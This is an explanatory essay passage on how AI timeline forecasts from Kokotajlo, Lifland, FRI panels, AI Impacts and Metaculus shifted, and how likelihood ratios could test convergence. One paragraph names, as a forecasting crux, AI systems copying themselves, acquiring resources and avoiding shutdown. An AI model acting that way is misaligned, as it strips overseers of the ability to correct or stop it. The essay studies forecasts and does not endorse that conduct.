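The milestones in AI forecasts are easy to confuse. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as his median for AI fully automating AI research, which is a different milestone from both automated coding and AGI. Several newspapers had earlier compared the year in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that he and others published in April 2025, with a date from the group's new model. They implied that the model's date was Kokotajlo's view, although it was based on Lifland's estimates. According to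 AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when the work began, but his median was already 2028 by the time the scenario came out.

### The same people nine months apart

Two colleagues may not be typical. The Forecasting Research Institute has a much larger panel, which includes AI scientists, economists, people who work in industry and policy, and "superforecasters", who have an excellent record of predicting events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from mid-2025 with answers from April and May 2026. Panelists were asked how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040, on a scale where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity.

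| Group | Average level in 2025 | Average level in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Experts, superforecasters and the public all moved in the same direction. The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17, but the gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81, so groups can move in the same direction and still end up further apart.

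The averages don't show how much individual forecasts moved in both directions. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. These people may have read the year's news in opposite ways, or they may answer a vague question differently on different days. The institute could estimate how much of the movement is noise by asking some panelists the same question again after a week without much news.

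This kind of noise affects specialists too. In a comment on the April update by Kokotajlo and colleagues, another forecaster wrote that his dates fell between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then checked his numbers more carefully and found that he was close to Lifland. He added that his views were not very stable when he reflected on them.

Experts on the panel disagree widely. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attribute roughly half of the variation in forecasts to differences between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. Even if the experts settled all their differences, they would still be quite uncertain. A single median shows neither how much they disagree nor how uncertain each of them is.

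### Near dates and far dates

The panel's forecasts differ much less for the near future than for later years. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability by METR's measure. The best result at the time was 1.5 hours. For the end of 2026, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. When asked what year AI would reach eight hours, the experts answered 2030, the superforecasters 2028 and the public 2037.

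The experts' two medians imply a sharp slowdown. They expected the horizon to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours, a little under 1.2 doublings, within eight months. They allowed three or four years for it to grow from 3.4 to 8 hours, which takes only slightly more doublings. Superforecasters expected less of a slowdown. Two people who make the same forecast for this year can therefore still disagree about whether the trend will last, and this year's results will not resolve their disagreement. The week-long horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra in November doesn't answer the eight-hour question either, because it comes from a new set of tasks and METR's usual horizon is for 50% reliability.

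The near-term forecasts could go out of date quickly. On 8 May, while the survey was still running, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, close to the experts' figure for the end of December. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, based on a survey from late 2025, had already suggested that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Panelists who repeatedly underestimate progress have a reason to predict earlier dates for later milestones, unless they think fast progress on benchmarks is weak evidence about those milestones.

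The panel has forecast AGI only once so far. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. To count as AGI, a system must do at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

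Because the dates are conditional, a person who gave exactly the experts' median answers would assign AGI a 50% overall chance by around 2056, not 2050. The conditional probability reaches 62.5% by then, and multiplying it by the 80% chance that the condition holds gives 50%.

The question also asks people to predict what other panelists will say, and this kind of wording has already led to an error. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* includes a correction to its description of an earlier question that asked for predictions of the panel's later judgement.

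In surveys of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, forecasts of advanced AI have moved earlier. The surveys ask when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The pooled date for an even chance of this was 2060 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in a later one. But when the 2023 survey asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. That change of wording moved the answer by 69 years, far more than the 18-year shift across the three surveys. The surveys also don't follow a fixed group of people, so we can't tell from them whether individuals changed their minds.

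### A median that moves later as time passes

In August 2025, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first "weakly general AI" was April 2027. By July 2026, it had moved to August 2028. Kokotajlo and Lifland, however, moved their dates about a year and a half earlier in the first months of 2026. These opposite shifts do not by themselves show that the same evidence drove the two groups apart.

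Part of the contrast between Kokotajlo and Metaculus depends on which months are compared. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was the end of 2029 in August 2025, December 2030 by January 2026, and about mid-2029 in April. Between August and January, his forecast and Metaculus's both moved later.

They were also forecasting different events. The Metaculus question requires a single system to pass a demanding version of the Turing test, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on the math section of an American college entrance exam, and learn an old video game from limited play. A forecaster could expect very capable AI soon and still give a late date, for instance because they doubt anyone will arrange the Turing test.

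Time alone can also move a median later. In a copy from February 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* shows a 25% chance of success by 25 December 2025, a 50% chance by October 2027 and a 75% chance by March 2032. The first date passed without success. A person who held exactly these opinions and learned nothing else would then have to spread all their probability over the remaining dates. The new median would be the date that originally had a probability of

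0.25 + 0.75/2 = 0.625

If the yearly chance of success is constant between the last two dates, waiting alone would have moved the median to around August 2029. A later copy of the Metaculus forecast, from about June 2026, shows a median of 23 June 2028. This is eight months later than the previous median, but more than a year earlier than August 2029. The move is therefore compatible with forecasters having become more optimistic about the pace of progress.

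This calculation treats the crowd as one person, but about 1,500 people had contributed by the first date and about 1,700 by the second, and some of them may not have updated for months. Earlier movements were much larger. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the median in early 2020.

The evidence that groups moved in opposite directions is therefore weak. In the best comparison, where the same people answered the same question, experts, superforecasters and the public all moved the same way, by different amounts.

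### Bringing the two sides together

The Forecasting Research Institute has also tried to resolve disagreements about AI by having people debate them. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a 169-person tournament, held from June to October 2022, that rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments about long-term risks. Participants first made forecasts alone, then debated them in teams that mixed experts and superforecasters.

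Months of debate barely narrowed the gap between superforecasters and AI experts. At the end, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave it 3%. Later events did not show which group to trust, since the two were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions settled by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated some AI results. On average, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%, but AI did reach that standard by then.

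In 2023 the institute ran a smaller "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Over eight weeks, 11 people who were concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics discussed their reasons and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. When the project ended, the median concerned participant gave a 20% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%. Neither side had moved substantially towards the other.

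One of the questions expected to do most to narrow the disagreement was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by 2030 that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even so, learning the answer was expected to close only about one percentage point of the twenty-point gap between sceptical and concerned participants. The two groups agreed more about the distant future. For severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being, the median sceptic gave 30% and the median concerned participant 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing, which questions with a 2030 deadline can't test very well.

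The study had 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it is weak evidence about how AI experts in general respond to argument. But it shows that careful people with plenty of time can fail to find a near-term observation that both sides expect to matter much.

A joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk* in November 2025 narrowed the disagreement but did not end it. Its signatories included Kokotajlo and Lifland from *AI 2027*, and Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who wrote the essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until there is strong AGI, but that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived in the near future. They also agreed that strong AGI might not arrive this decade, that alignment is unsolved, and that AI companies should be more transparent.

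The two sides agreed that AI will probably reach the top of most existing benchmarks soon, though it may still fail at everyday tasks. This was their most revealing agreement for merging, because a result both sides already expect can't do much to bring their views together when it happens. The benchmark example in the previous section is similar, except that here the two sides stated their expectations in advance.

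A dispute over a forecasting benchmark shows the same difficulty on a smaller scale. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment objects to how the Forecasting Research Institute summarised a survey on when AI will outperform top forecasters. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer. It maintains that the full report differs greatly from the summary. It may be easier to agree on when AI passes a benchmark.

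### Telling slow merging from lasting disagreement

As with the coin tosses, two people's probabilities can move further apart for a while even when they interpret the evidence identically. Suppose both sides of the adversarial collaboration saw a warning sign and agreed that it was 58 times as likely to appear if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. Their probabilities of a catastrophe would rise from 20% and 0.12% to 94% and 6.5%.

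Evidence that two people interpret the same way shifts their log-odds equally, so it is better to compare changes in log-odds than changes in probability. If an event raises one person's log-odds much more than another's, they either disagree about what it means or have learned different things. Since people can always explain afterwards why an event fitted their view, they should state their likelihood ratios before it happens.

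A survey can obtain likelihood ratios by asking people how a given result would change their probability for a claim. Someone who now gives a claim a probability of 0.2, and says that a certain result would raise it to 0.375, has implied a ratio of 2.4, because the odds would go from 0.25 to 0.6. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) used a similar approach in a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, asking 8 experts and 10 superforecasters to forecast AI progress and its effects on society in several hypothetical cases. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also asks for forecasts under different scenarios of AI progress.

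One likelihood ratio is not enough, though. Suppose Ben gives a probability of 0.2 to AI soon being able to do most paid work, and a research group plans a series of trials on tasks that customers have paid for. He thinks each trial has a 90% chance of success if the claim is true. He might be certain that if the claim is false, each trial has a 37.5% chance of success, independently of the others. Or he might think that if the claim is false, there is a 25% chance that developers have trained their systems for this kind of trial, which would make the success rate 90% anyway, and that the rate is otherwise 20%. On both views, the first trial has a 37.5% chance of success if the claim is false, so a success gives a ratio of 2.4.

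| Successes in a row | Ben's probability if he is certain of the rate | Ben's probability if he suspects special training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.50 |

On the first view, each success counts as much as the last, and he will soon agree with anyone who believes the claim. On the second, the whole series can never multiply his odds by more than 4. The organisers of a survey should therefore ask him how likely he would think the claim was after one success and after ten. If his two answers are nearly the same, more trials of the same kind will not persuade him, and the organisers should instead test his suspicion, for instance with tasks that developers could not have seen. The two questions would take a panelist only a few minutes. The numbers here are illustrative.

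Existing efforts supply parts of such a test. In January 2026 Lifland asked people to predict the year's AI benchmark scores, revenues, coding uplift and public opinion. Their answers record how probable they consider each result, but not how it would change their views. Lifland and colleagues also check events against *AI 2027*, and found in August that events were moving at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed. These events are evidence for the scenario only if they were less probable on a rival view. Some of them probably were, but a comparison with one scenario can't show by how much.

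Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave a probability of around 6% to Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027. In the same post, it defined the prediction more precisely, described what would have to happen along the way for it to be likely, and said it wished Anthropic had made intermediate predictions of its own. A sceptic could likewise say which events before, for example, 2028 would be surprising if AI remains a normal technology.

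The two sides would then need to choose events for which their ratios differ from 1 but are as close to each other as possible, name the test conditions, and agree on who decides the result. If they could find no such events, that would suggest that their disagreement would last, at least for the kinds of evidence they had considered. If they found some and their answers changed as they had said they would, a few years of results could bring them much closer, though they might move apart again later if each had kept a small doubt about how the signals work.
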